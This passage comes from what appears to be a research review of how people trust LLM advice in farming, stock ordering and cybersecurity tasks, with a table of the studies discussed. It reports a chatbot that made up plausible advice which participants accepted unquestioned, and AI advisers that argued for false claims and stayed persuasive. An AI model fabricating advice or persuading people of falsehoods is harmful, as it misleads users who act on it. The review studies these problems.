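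The trial most relevant to appropriate trust is in northern Nigeria. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a plan to follow 1,680 maize-growing households until the end of 2027. One group gets a chatbot that gives a single estimate of the return on fertiliser. Three other groups get a chatbot that also describes how much the return could vary with the harvest and prices. One of these three also watches a short video about risk, and another plays an investment game that encourages players to ask the chatbot about risk.

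The researchers will measure both trust in the advice and farmers' spending on fertiliser. They can then test whether information about uncertainty changes real spending, as well as whether farmers like receiving it. They will still need to assess the advice separately to know which changes in spending were improvements.

### When the advice is wrong

Farmers will receive some wrong advice from LLM tools. According to *AI Tools Show Lacking When it comes to Agricultural Decision-Making* (2026), researchers at Penn State Extension asked eight of these tools ten practical questions about growing cucumbers and got inconsistent results. The test does not show whether a grower would have noticed the mistakes.

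Two studies outside farming and logistics come closer to measuring whether people rely on advice appropriately. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) gave some people a good chatbot and others a deliberately bad one for tasks involving cybersecurity policy. For example, the bad chatbot recommended disabling the screen lock on a device used for working from home. Participants completed 16 of 30 tasks using incorrect advice.

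Many participants recognised that the advice was wrong. Five rated their trust in the chatbot as low and did not follow its advice, but four others rated theirs as very low and completed the task anyway. These four resemble the dispatcher who doubted her routing system but followed its plan.

The good chatbot also made up some of its advice, and participants who received this advice did not question it. Even the researchers noticed only when they analysed the records. The participants were suspicious of advice that sounded unwise, but not of plausible advice from a chatbot that otherwise seemed reliable. An order of 180 units, with a paragraph about a promotion, would be much more like the plausible advice.

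*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested whether people learn from an adviser's record. In four experiments, participants had repeated conversations with AI advisers that argued for true or false claims. The participants adjusted to the quality of the advice only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

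AI advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only if participants could discuss the question with them and were already confident of the true answer. This gives a firm reason to expect trouble with a new product, because the planner doesn't yet know its normal demand and won't learn for weeks how her first orders turned out. The firm could reduce the second problem by showing her what the best order would have been, given actual demand, for each past recommendation.

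| Study | People | What it measured | Right and wrong advice separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | 69 classroom participants | Profit and average departures from the LLM's orders | No |
| Li and colleagues | 36 farmers | Stated trust | No |
| Li and colleagues | 30 extension officers | Stated confidence and acceptance of drafts | No |
| 60 Decibels | 450 farmers | Stated trust and self-reported acceptance | No |
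| Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues | Over 300 active users | Stated trust and experience | No |
| Rural 21 | Farmers in India and Kenya | Stated trust | No |
| Collis and colleagues | Over 800 farmers | Mainly satisfaction | No |
| *Kissan-Dost* | Farmers | Frequency of use | No |
| *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* | People doing cybersecurity tasks | Stated trust and acceptance | In part: it counts wrong advice followed |
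| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* | Participants in four experiments | Persuasion by accurate and inaccurate advisers | Yes |

None of the table's seven studies of stock ordering and farming reports acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Two other studies do so at least in part, but they didn't involve the kind of operational decisions planners or farmers make. The table doesn't cover control rooms, aviation, maintenance or emergency services, so the count can't be extended to them. Neither the wheat study nor the Nebraska trial shows how many mistakes people missed.

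Baek and colleagues may already have most of the data needed to judge whether participants relied on the LLM appropriately when ordering stock. They recorded every order, and the demand and deliveries in each game were fixed in advance. For each period, they could ask experts what order made sense given what the participant knew at the time, then compare how often participants kept the LLM's number when it was close to that order and when it was far off. This would distinguish a participant who changed only the bad recommendations from one who always ordered halfway between the rule's number and the LLM's.
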